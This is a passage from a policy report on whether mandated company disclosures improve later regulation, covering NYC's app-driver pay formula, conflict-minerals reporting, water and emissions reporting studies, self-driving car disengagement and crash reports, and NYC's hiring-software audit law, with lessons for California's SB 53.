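New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses taxis and other hired cars. In 2014 it began requiring companies that dispatch pre-booked cars to submit trip records, according to its *Notice of Promulgation* (2021). After Uber withheld some of its records, a city tribunal suspended five of its six bases, the licensed businesses through which it dispatched cars, in January 2015, according to TIME's *All But 1 of Uber’s NYC Bases Suspended After Failing to Supply*.

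The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission added drop-off times and locations to these records to enforce limits on how long drivers work, not to regulate pay. But once it knew when each trip started and ended, it could also calculate how long drivers waited between passengers.

Trip records didn't show what drivers earned. After drivers complained about low pay at a 2017 hearing, the commission used its regulatory powers to get earnings records from the large app companies for four separate weeks in 2016 and 2017. It gave two economists the records and a draft pay policy to evaluate. Their report, *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers* (Parrott and Reich, 2018), covered about 61,000 drivers who worked in one week of October 2017. The median driver made $14.25 an hour after expenses, and 85% made less than the city's target of $17.22.

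The target was the equivalent of a $15 hourly minimum wage for people who are not employees. Adding 90 cents for paid time off and $1.32 for the payroll tax that an employer would otherwise pay brought the total to $17.22 an hour, or 28.7 cents a minute. Parrott and Reich estimated that a driver's expenses for a Toyota Camry were $20,295 a year, or 58 cents a mile over 35,000 miles.

Paying these rates only while a passenger was in the car would leave drivers far below the target, because they also spend time waiting and driving to pickups. The formula therefore divides by the utilization rate, the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers:

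Minimum pay for a trip = ($0.580 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilization rate

Parrott and Reich proposed a separate utilization rate for each company, updated every quarter. Shared rides would earn an extra $1 per pickup. Quartz's *Uber drivers in New York could earn more with this simple formula* gives the utilization rates for 2017, and the table applies them to an unshared trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes.

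| Company | Utilization rate | Working time per 30 passenger minutes | Pay for time | Pay for expenses | Minimum for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via | 70% | 43 minutes | $12.30 | $6.21 | $18.51 |
| Uber and Lyft | 58% | 52 minutes | $14.84 | $7.50 | $22.34 |
| Juno | 50% | 60 minutes | $17.22 | $8.70 | $25.92 |

Juno's drivers had passengers half the time, so a 30-minute trip took an hour of work on average, and the formula pays $17.22 for that hour. Via's drivers were busier and could make the same hourly amount with lower pay per trip. The formula ensures this hourly pay only for the average driver. An Uber driver who had passengers only 45% of the time would make about $13.36 an hour, because the formula would still use the company's rate of 58%.

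Dividing by utilization also gives companies a reason to keep drivers busy. If Uber raised its rate from 58% to 62%, the minimum for the same trip would fall from $22.34 to $20.90 without lowering drivers' hourly pay. A simple increase in pay per trip might not have raised hourly pay, because it would attract more drivers to compete for the same passengers. Parrott and Reich write that their analysis pointed to including utilization in the formula for this reason, which is unusually direct evidence that data affected the content of a rule.

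The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission adopted the rule in December 2018, and it took effect in February 2019. The commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2018) cites the companies' earnings data and raises the mileage rate to 63.1 cents, which brings the minimum for the sample trip to $23.00 at 58% utilization. Lyft sued and lost, partly because the courts found that facts and analysis supported the rule.

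A comparison within the same industry suggests that the city needed the data to set a pay standard. Parrott and Reich noted that the city had too little information on earnings at traditional car services to write a pay standard for them. In February 2026 the large app companies were still the only for-hire car businesses that had to report driver pay, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026), and the pay standard still covered only them. The city had other reasons to leave out small companies, including their lack of economies of scale.

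### Where the driver data fell short

The official forecast of drivers' raises doubled in six months. In July 2018, Parrott and Reich expected drivers below the target to get an average raise of 22.5% after expenses. *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*, an update by Parrott, Reich and colleagues that used new data and a new estimate of expenses, put the raise at 45% and estimated that 96% of drivers would benefit. The companies' records weren't enough to determine what drivers spent on their cars, so the result depended heavily on an estimate from outside the mandated data.

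Drivers' pay appears to have risen less than the city predicted. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, analyzed nearly 500 million trips and found that companies paid at least the minimum on 99% of them after the first month. Average hourly pay before expenses rose by $2.48, from $28.27 in June 2018 to $30.75 in June 2019. The city had predicted more than twice that, $5.32, for a typical driver. Not all of the actual increase can be credited to the pay standard, because a cap on vehicles and a new congestion charge took effect at around the same time.

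Average pay in June 2018 was already higher than the $27.86 an hour before expenses that the rule was meant to produce. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the later study counted an hour only once when a driver had two apps open. But the difference suggests that the city's first estimate of working time was rough.

Companies also found that they could raise their utilization rates by logging off idle drivers. If a driver is logged in for ten hours and has passengers for five, the utilization rate is 50%. Logging the driver off for two of the idle hours raises the rate to 62.5%, even though the driver has carried no additional passengers. Uber and Lyft stopped accepting new drivers in April 2019, as the city had hoped, but they also began locking existing drivers out of their apps when demand was low. They did so again in 2024.

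The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) describes these lockouts as manipulation and acknowledges that the original 58% was based on limited samples from the companies. By then the city had more than five years of detailed reports, and it used those from a year without lockouts to set new rates of 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance. It also stopped updating the rates automatically. Companies must now generally give a driver 72 hours' notice of a lockout and let anyone who has logged in keep working for 16 hours. Continued reporting let the city find and fix a flaw in its rule, but only after drivers had lost income because of it.

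Governments can also make rules without good company data. Seattle lacked Uber's and Lyft's records and relied largely on a driver survey, according to SCC Insight's *The war heats up over Seattle’s attempts to regulate Uber and Lyft* (2020). In *A Minimum Compensation Standard for Seattle TNC Drivers*, Parrott and Reich estimated that drivers made $9.73 an hour after expenses. A Cornell team commissioned by Uber and Lyft concluded that most drivers were not poorly paid, according to Fox Business' *Most Uber, Lyft drivers in Seattle not poorly paid*. Seattle still adopted a pay standard in 2020, though better records might have narrowed the argument about how high the minimum should be.

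### Conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed companies investigate and report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors. Armed groups in Congo had financed themselves by controlling mines and trade routes for these metals, which manufacturers use in phones, cars and jewelry.

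The SEC adopted its rule in 2012, and about 1,300 companies filed the first reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that most couldn't determine which country their minerals came from. A phone maker may be many transactions away from a mine, and smelters mix ore from different places. The law depended on information that many companies didn't have and couldn't cheaply get.

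In 2014 a federal appeals court also struck down the requirement that companies describe products as not "found to be DRC conflict free," holding that it violated the First Amendment. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the report. The duty to file remains, but Congress has never passed a general ban on buying from mines that finance armed groups or required companies to buy only from certified smelters.

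The SEC could hardly have written such a rule itself, because its job is to protect investors and it has no general authority over mining or imports. The European Union did adopt a substantive rule in 2017, which has required large importers of the four metals to check their supply chains since 2021. The EU drew on international guidelines as well as the American experience, so foreign lawmakers may have learned something from the reports, but it is hard to tell what they learned.

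Disclosure can change behavior even when no rule follows. Some companies pressed smelters to accept audits, while others avoided Central African minerals, which hurt miners who had nothing to do with armed groups. A legislature that wants only information may therefore still cause some of the side effects of a substantive rule.

### What the successful cases have in common

The four tests of use give these results:

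| Case | Did the data exist in time? | Did officials cite them? | Did they change the content? | Could other sources have replaced them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic air pollutants, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it | Partly, with surveys and state data |
| Community Reinvestment Act standards, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes, examiners used them to judge lending | Not on a national scale |
| Building emissions, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the caps and later the categories | Partly, with utility records |
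| Driver pay, 2018 | Yes, but only four weeks of earnings | Yes | Yes, through the utilization rate | Poorly, as Seattle found |
| Conflict minerals | Reports since 2014 | No general federal rule followed | No general federal rule followed | No general federal rule followed |

In the last three cases where a rule followed, officials could count something the same way at every company: loan applications, energy per square foot or minutes with a passenger. The unit was also close to what the rule controlled. Pounds of toxic chemicals were easy to count too, but they didn't correspond to harm, and the inventory had less visible influence on the rule's content. Conflict minerals had no such unit. A regulator would learn little about who controlled the mines from a report that a company had asked 200 suppliers and received 140 answers.

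Records on individual companies or buildings mattered because averages don't show who would have to change. Parrott and Reich needed each driver's trips and pay to calculate that 85% of drivers earned less than the target. An industry average would have shown only that typical pay was low. SB 53's anonymized yearly reports could omit this kind of detail.

Outside researchers contributed most where they could add to or reinterpret the official data. The Boston Fed collected the credit histories that the mortgage law had left out. The city agreed to give Koustas and colleagues trip records with drivers' identities removed, and it reviewed their draft to protect confidentiality. A similar arrangement could be harder in California, because SB 53's sharing clause names only government bodies as recipients of incident reports.

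The taxi commission could also suspend a company that withheld records, demand more data, and write a pay rule based on what it learned. Parrott and Reich, in *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standards*, later used more than 18 million trip records to advise Minnesota, where the legislature set minimum rates by statute in 2024. A legislature can therefore be the body that acts on the data, provided it is willing to do so.

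None of these features guarantees a rule. The EPA's greenhouse gas program has all of them, yet it has led to few emission limits. The EPA also had authority over toxic air pollutants for two decades before 1990 and barely used it. And a determined city can regulate without the companies' records, as Seattle did.

### Why famous cases can mislead

People who look for examples of disclosure leading to regulation tend to find cases in which regulation followed, because few researchers write histories of reporting laws whose forms went unread. Any pattern in these cases could also appear where no regulation followed, and a handful of cases chosen this way can't show whether it does.

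A second problem would remain even with a complete list of disclosure laws. Suppose there are 200 public issues, 100 of which have a strong political movement behind them. Legislatures pass disclosure laws on 80 of those 100 issues and on 20 of the others. Suppose also that disclosure has no effect on whether substantive rules follow, and that they eventually follow on 50% of the issues with a strong movement and 10% of those without one.

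| | Strong movement | Weak movement | Issues with a substantive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 issues with a disclosure law | 80 issues, 40 rules | 20 issues, 2 rules | 42% |
| 100 issues without one | 20 issues, 10 rules | 80 issues, 8 rules | 18% |

In this invented example, the movement caused both the disclosure laws and the substantive rules. Substantive rules are therefore more than twice as common after disclosure laws, even though the disclosure laws didn't cause them.

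The real cases fit this explanation well. Proxmire and the campaigners against redlining wanted banks to lend in poor neighborhoods, and they got a disclosure law and, within two years, a lending law. Bhopal helped produce the Toxics Release Inventory and was also a reason for the chemical accident provisions in the 1990 amendments. New York's government already wanted to cut emissions from buildings when owners filed their first reports. Drivers were campaigning for higher pay before the city asked for earnings records.

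A better comparison would include places that passed similar disclosure laws but no further rules. For example, dozens of US cities require building owners to report energy use, but only a minority have gone on to require cuts in energy use or emissions. Anyone who studied only New York would think that caps were the normal next step. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the disclosed data, since the cities that adopted caps may have had stronger climate movements.

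Selection bias is a bigger problem for judging whether rules follow disclosure than for judging whether data improved a particular rule. Political pressure could explain why New York raised drivers' pay, but not why the formula divided by 0.58. Tracing a number from a report into a regulation is therefore stronger evidence of the data's influence than showing that one law came after another. But the driver case is well known partly because the number is so easy to trace, so it can't show how often mandated data enter rules this way.

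## Statistical studies of mandatory disclosure

Researchers can avoid some of these selection problems by comparing firms that a disclosure law covers with similar firms that it doesn't. Most of the studies below concern pollution, and they measure how companies and utilities respond to reporting requirements, not whether later rules improve. The findings still matter to anyone who uses the reports to write a rule, because a law that changes firms' behavior also changes what their reports describe.

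### Drinking-water reports

In 1996 Congress required water utilities to give customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities with more than 500 customers had to publish theirs, for example in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide a copy on request. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used this cutoff to study 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. They matched each system above the cutoff with a similar one below it.

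Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change among firms that a law covers and subtracts the change over the same period among firms that it doesn't. The result is the law's effect, provided the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The table shows approximate health violations per year for every 1,000 systems in the matched groups.

| | Before 1998 | From 1998 | Change |
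|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that had to publish | 127 | 104 | −23 |
| Systems that reported on request | 117 | 133 | +16 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −39 |

After adjusting for system size and state trends, Baker and colleagues estimated the reduction at about 33%, and it lasted for at least the four years they could observe. But 16 of the 39 violations in the simple calculation come from the smaller systems getting worse. They count as an effect of disclosure only if the larger systems would have got worse too without it. Baker and colleagues found that the two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 1998, which makes this assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

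*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008), an earlier study of 517 systems in Massachusetts, found a larger effect. It compared utilities that had to mail the report to every customer with smaller ones that didn't. Mailing appeared to cut total violations by 30 to 44% and health violations by 40 to 57%. The national study found no similarly robust effect of mailing for utilities that already had to publish the report. Massachusetts had too few utilities of each size to separate the effects of mailing and publishing, so the earlier figures may partly reflect publishing.

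It isn't clear why the utilities improved. They already had to report violations to the state, so regulators learned nothing new from the law. Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, thought that utilities feared a political response from customers. The national study found no difference by customers' income, race or voting, and Baker and colleagues lean toward thinking that utilities learned from preparing the reports. But this doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the small utilities in the comparison group had to prepare reports too.

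The main weakness of the national study is that it relies on a federal database to which states correctly reported only about 76% of health violations, according to a government audit. The missing violations would mostly make the estimate less precise if they were spread evenly, but the estimate could be wrong if states became more or less likely to report violations by large systems after 1998.

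### Greenhouse gas reports

The EPA's greenhouse gas program allows a similar comparison between facilities above and below its 25,000-ton threshold. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied 2,055 US power plants from 2004 to 2018. After the program began in 2010, plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to plants that didn't have to report. The government had already published emissions data for both groups, so the study measures the effect of making public information easier to find and use.

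The biggest doubt is about natural gas, which became cheap over the same period. Coal and oil plants in the program were more likely than those outside it to switch fuels. Yang and colleagues ask why a coal plant just above the threshold would switch when a similar one just below it didn't, if price were the only reason. But few such pairs can exist, because coal power produces roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a coal plant below the threshold would therefore average less than 3 megawatts of output. The comparison is largely between big plants and very small ones, and the two groups may have responded differently to gas prices.

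Yang and colleagues also found signs that companies gamed the threshold. Companies with both reporting and non-reporting plants let emission rates at their non-reporting plants rise by 25 to 56%, compared with plants whose owners didn't report at all. Yang and colleagues found no overall reduction at the company level and concluded that companies had shifted emissions to plants that didn't report.

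The shift, if real, is unlikely to have canceled the gains. A 56% rise at a plant emitting 20,000 tons adds 11,200 tons, while a 7% cut at a plant emitting 200,000 tons saves 14,000, and many power plants emit far more than that. The company-level result is also imprecise, because only about 50 of its 744 yearly observations cover companies without a reporting plant. Its margin of error barely excludes a 7% fall, if at all.

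Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared US industrial facilities, excluding power plants, with Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013. Canadian facilities make a useful comparison because they had similar markets and had been publishing their emissions since 2004. The US facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones after the EPA published the first reports in January 2012.

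The cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily move abroad, such as cement, which suggests that companies hadn't simply moved the emissions elsewhere. Tomar thinks facilities used the reports to compare themselves with competitors. Emissions within each industry became 20 to 31% less spread out. A facility's position relative to its peers also predicted how much it later cut its emissions, but only when Tomar used figures the peers had already published.

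US facilities began measuring their emissions and reporting them to the EPA in 2010, before the data became public. Tomar found no significant reduction in emissions during this private stage, but this result relies on statistical estimates of the facilities' 2008 and 2009 emissions because most had no records for those years. The main estimate uses only two years of data from before publication, too few to show convincingly that US and Canadian emissions were following the same trend. Canadian facilities also make up only a tenth of the sample and emit about twice as much each as US facilities.

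If the pattern holds for AI, the frameworks companies publish under SB 53 should affect their conduct more than the confidential reports they send to Cal OES. Those reports may then be a better record of how companies behave when the public isn't watching, if the companies are candid.

The two studies reach different conclusions about what companies feared. Yang and colleagues found larger emissions cuts at plants owned by S&P 500 companies and attribute them to pressure from shareholders. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors or customers, but the cuts were larger in states whose senators supported action on climate change. That would mean companies were responding partly to the chance of a later law. Ratchet effect theory predicts that firms expecting such a law will hide how much they can cut. These facilities appear to have made cuts instead, perhaps because outsiders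 could compare their reported emissions.

An 8% reduction also doesn't necessarily mean that total pollution fell. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the program reduced their emissions relative to their size more than other companies did, but did not reduce their absolute emissions more.

### Rules for firms that don't report

These results complicate the use of early reports as evidence for a rule that covers more firms. Before 1998 the larger water systems had slightly more violations than the smaller systems they were matched with, but afterwards the smaller systems had about 28% more. An official who assumed in 2000 that the published reports described every utility would have underestimated violations at those that didn't publish, and probably the cost of fixing them. A legislature that used large AI developers' reports to write rules for smaller developers could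 make the same mistake.

For firms that do report, a regulator may credit a new rule with reductions that disclosure has already achieved. Suppose the rule requires a 10% cut from 2010 emissions. If publishing the figures has already cut emissions by 8%, the rule adds only about two percentage points, and the regulator should compare the rule's cost with that smaller benefit.

A government can reduce both problems by collecting a round of reports before it publishes any. The EPA effectively did this, although facilities knew that publication was coming. A government can also survey a one-time sample of firms below the threshold to see whether they resemble the firms that report.

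### When only the reports improve

Water systems can lower their recorded violations by taking extra samples, without making the water cleaner. Under the bacteria rule of the time, a large system was in violation if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A system with three positives out of 40 samples has a rate of 7.5%, which is a violation. If it takes 20 more samples and all are negative, the rate falls to exactly 5%, which is not. In *Sampling Out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found that the Massachusetts systems with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them. Their data overlap with those of the 2008 study, so part of the improvement it credits to mailed reports could have come from extra sampling. Baker and colleagues couldn't test for this nationally because they would have needed paper records from more than 46,000 systems.

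Other utilities reported lead levels that were, suspiciously often, just low enough to avoid further requirements. Federal rules require more testing when lead exceeds 0.005 milligrams per liter and costly repairs when it exceeds 0.015. Before the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, became a national scandal in 2016, about 3% of medium-sized systems reported a value exactly at one of these thresholds, more than ordinary rounding would explain. Such reports almost disappeared afterwards, according to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*. The researchers don't allege deliberate fraud.

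Reports can also make things look worse than they are. Reported violations of drinking-water standards doubled between 1982 and 2015. In *Water Works*, Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note that stricter standards or fuller reporting could explain the increase. They compared 266 million test results from 48 states with current standards and found that the share of readings above those standards fell by half from 2003 to 2019. A legislator who saw only the count of violations could have concluded that the water was getting dirtier.

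The Toxics Release Inventory has similar problems. Many of its figures are estimates because the laws behind it don't require companies to monitor their releases, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*. A 2006 comparison with EPA air monitors found that large drops in reported emissions didn't always come with similar drops in the chemicals the monitors detected. The monitors are an imperfect check because they also detect pollution from traffic and from plants that don't report. But a rule-maker shouldn't treat the reports as proof of progress if reported emissions fall sharply while the air around the plants stays the same.

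The same researchers tested the reports with Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many sets of real-world numbers. About 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, and people who invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. Reports of lead and nitric acid emissions didn't fit it, which suggests that plants weren't estimating those emissions accurately. A later test found that the inventory did fit the pattern and showed no sign of widespread manipulation.

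A good result on this test is only mildly reassuring. If every plant used an emission factor that was half the true value, the reported total would be half the real one, but the first digits would still follow Benford's law. The test can detect made-up numbers but not bad formulas, such as those that hid methane leaks.

Some changes in the inventory come from the way companies fill in the forms. Companies that send chemicals to public sewage plants can edit the EPA's default assumptions about how much ends up in the environment without providing evidence. EPA (2020), an internal audit, found that these edits reduced the releases reported from 2014 to 2017 by 3.4 million pounds, or about 19%. Some of the edits may well have been right, since a company can have better information about its waste than a national default provides, but the agency couldn't tell. Errors can also inflate reported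 emissions. ProPublica investigated alarming emissions in the inventory and found that they had never happened.

Better enforcement can also make a trend harder to interpret. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) found that companies reported more accurately after the EPA tightened its oversight in 2001. The later figures are more reliable, but a comparison of lead emissions before and after 2001 partly measures the change in accuracy.

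Poli, Couleau and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Violations*, suggest checking first whether a water provider reports at all, then whether it takes the required samples, and then whether those samples show a violation. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be to record which developers filed reports and how hard they looked for incidents before comparing how many they found. Statistical tests of digits or thresholds won't help much, because they need thousands of entries and SB 53 covers only a few companies. Officials would need an independent measurement of what developers report, similar to the EPA's air monitors.

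### Measuring whether later rules are better

All of these studies measure emissions, violations or the accuracy of reports, not the quality of later rules, so they do not show whether earlier mandated disclosure improved those rules.

The accuracy of official forecasts is probably the best way to judge a rule, since officials publish them before the rule takes effect and anyone can check them later. Researchers could also look at whether the rule survives in court, but a weak rule that nobody challenges would score well. They could count how often officials revise it, but a revision can be a sign of learning, as it was with New York's driver pay formula. The city's forecast of drivers' raises was far off even though officials had the companies' pay records, but one case can't show whether such records generally make forecasts more accurate.

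A better design would compare cities that capped building emissions after years of mandatory energy reports with cities that capped them without such reports. Researchers would check each city's forecast of how many buildings would exceed the cap against the first emissions reports filed under it. Cities that collect energy reports may also have more capable staff, who could make better forecasts anyway, so researchers should also compare groups of buildings within each city. In New York, for instance, larger buildings had been reporting for years before smaller ones had to, and the city's cap applies to most buildings in both groups.

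In an invented example, the forecast for a city like New York is wrong by 3 percentage points for large buildings and 9 for smaller ones. In a city with no earlier reports, the errors are 11 and 13. Large buildings are easier to forecast in both cities, by 6 points in the first and 2 in the second. The 4-point difference is an estimate of what the additional years of reports contributed.

Finding enough cities is difficult because few have adopted caps, and probably even fewer did so without earlier reports. Researchers might have to compare cities that had two years of reports with cities that had ten. They would also need to account for how strict each cap is, because it is easy to predict that almost no building will exceed a very loose one.

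It would take less work to redo an old forecast without the mandated data. Using only the surveys and utility records available in 2019, economists could predict how many New York buildings would exceed the first cap, then compare their error with the city's. The forecasters shouldn't know the outcome, which may be hard to arrange for a law this well known. The comparison would show how much the reports could have improved the forecast, but not whether officials would have written a worse rule without them.

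## Reporting on automated vehicles and hiring software

Governments already mandate disclosures about two uses of AI, self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants. California has required companies to report on their self-driving tests since 2014, and the federal government has collected crash reports since 2021. New York City has required employers to publish audits of hiring software since July 2023. In each case, officials had to choose what companies should report before knowing which substantive rules they would want.

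### Counting human takeovers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement happens when the human test driver takes over or the software hands back control. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to give the type of road, the cause in plain language and who started the takeover. They also had to report how many miles each car drove autonomously each month, so anyone could work out the average distance between disengagements.

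The average number of miles between disengagements was a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 50 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 10 times. The first company averages 2,000 miles between disengagements and the second 10,000, although their cars drive equally well. A company could also improve its average by testing on quiet suburban roads.

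The rule counted only technical failures and takeovers that safety required, which should have limited this problem. But deciding whether safety required a takeover means guessing what the car would have done next. The California DMV also later described the rule differently, writing in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones. If the DMV's description didn't match the rule's text, companies probably disagreed about what to count too.

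The last reports under this rule cover more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. They are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They also leave out cars with a deployment permit, which a company needs to go beyond testing, so they covered less of a company's driving as it moved into commercial service. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *AB3061*, would have extended the reports to deployed cars, but it did not become law.

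### What California changed

The California DMV proposed new regulations in April 2025 and adopted them a year later. The first draft still required a company applying to test without a driver to report how many disengagements it had in the past year and explain each one, according to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Companies objected that many disengagements had nothing to do with safety. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) explains that the agency had accepted this argument by December. The final version dropped disengagement reports.

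| Subject | Earlier DMV reports | Regulations adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeovers | All disengagements in testing, once a year | Only takeovers after a system failure, every month in testing |
| Driverless cars that get stuck | No separate report | A report on each case |
| Hard braking | No report | Each event in testing above a fixed threshold |
| Miles driven | Testing only | Testing and deployment |
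| Crashes | The state's own form | The same reports that companies file with the federal government |

The braking reports leave companies little room for judgment. A braking event must be reported if the car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Software can find every such event in the car's records. The DMV had also wanted an explanation of what caused each event, but dropped this after companies complained about the manual work. The reports will show how often cars brake hard but not why, unless the DMV asks.

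The reports that replaced disengagement reports still depend on companies' judgment about what to count. They count system failures, defined as malfunctions or degradations that stop the software from driving reliably. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic while all its sensors and computers work normally, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The new count may therefore miss some of the worst driving errors, even if it is easier to interpret than the old one.

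Police officers can now also issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices give the DMV information that doesn't depend on a company noticing its own mistakes.

Under the new regulations, a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can apply to test them without one. The California DMV based this minimum on testing data from companies that had already received driverless permits. California had not allowed automated heavy trucks on its roads, so the agency used mileage from other places to set their minimum at 500,000 miles.

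The data showed how far successful applicants had driven, but not how far a company needs to drive to show that its cars are safe. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. An average driver therefore has about a 90% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that a car drives better than a person. The DMV says it will treat the figure only as a minimum and consider other evidence.

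### Federal crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes two kinds of technology the order covers. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed but need a human to supervise.

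A crash is much easier to define than a disengagement, but crash totals can mislead. NHTSA warns that some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer reports, so better monitoring can make a company's vehicles look more dangerous.

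The second Trump administration kept the order but relaxed it. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that some people had expected a repeal. Since June 16, 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. According to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), they also no longer have to report minor self-driving crashes that cause less than $1,000 in property damage. The exemption reduces paperwork, but because of it, a fall in reported crashes after that date doesn't show that the cars got safer.

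California now requires companies to send it the federal reports on crashes in the state. If NHTSA cancels its order, the June 2025 reporting requirements will continue to apply in California. This protects the state from losing its data when a federal program ends, as AI developers' reporting under President Biden's executive order did.

### Why a crash count needs a mileage count

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Without that figure, nobody can calculate crashes per mile. The table shows two invented companies.

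| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 8 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 1 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 8 |
| Crashes per million miles on city streets | 11 | 8 |

Company A had 20 crashes and Company B had 8, but Company A drove ten times as far, so its crash rate was a quarter of Company B's. Someone who saw only the crash reports would think Company A was more dangerous.

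The last row reverses the ranking again. Company A drove 9 million miles on freeways, with 9 crashes, and 1 million on city streets, with 11. Company B drove only on city streets. A city deciding which company to allow on its streets should probably prefer Company B, at least if the streets and the crashes were similar. Officials can correct the first mistake with total mileage, but to correct the second they would need mileage by type of road.

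Some companies, including Waymo, publish their mileage voluntarily, but a company with a bad crash rate has less reason to do so. California's new regulations require every company with a permit to report its mileage. The California DMV's explanation of the testing rule mentions totals for each type of permit, but not for each type of road.

### How regulators used the crash reports

NHTSA can use crash reports to find defects even without mileage data, because a single crash can justify an inquiry. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. After the company reported the crash, the DMV quickly revoked its permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. NHTSA also made inquiries, and in 2022 Pony.ai recalled the software in three vehicles.

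In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after it found four reports of crashes in which the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was on and visibility was poor, for example because of sun glare or fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to reliably estimate how often the software fails, but the similar conditions gave investigators an idea of what to look for.

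The reports are useful as evidence for later rules only if they describe what happened. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which regulators learned about from the full video. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

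NHTSA's order also didn't cover dangerous driving that didn't end in a crash. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. They hit nobody, so the order didn't require Waymo to report these incidents. News coverage of a similar incident in Atlanta prompted a federal investigation, and Austin's school district had videos from cameras on its buses. Waymo recalled its software that December.

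The reports have had less influence on substantive rules. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national program for self-driving vehicles, drawing partly on its experience with the crash order. Participants would have to report mileage as well as crashes, apparently because the agency had learned that its own data lacked mileage. That experience helped improve the reporting requirements, but it doesn't establish how safe a self-driving car should have to be.

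### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias and publish the results. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 can still comply.

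For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. The students searched in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer as if they were looking for a job. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's other employers.

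Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether about 95% of these employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools at all. Others may have an audit under way, or may have posted one where the students didn't find it. Many may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, which is easy to do under its definition.

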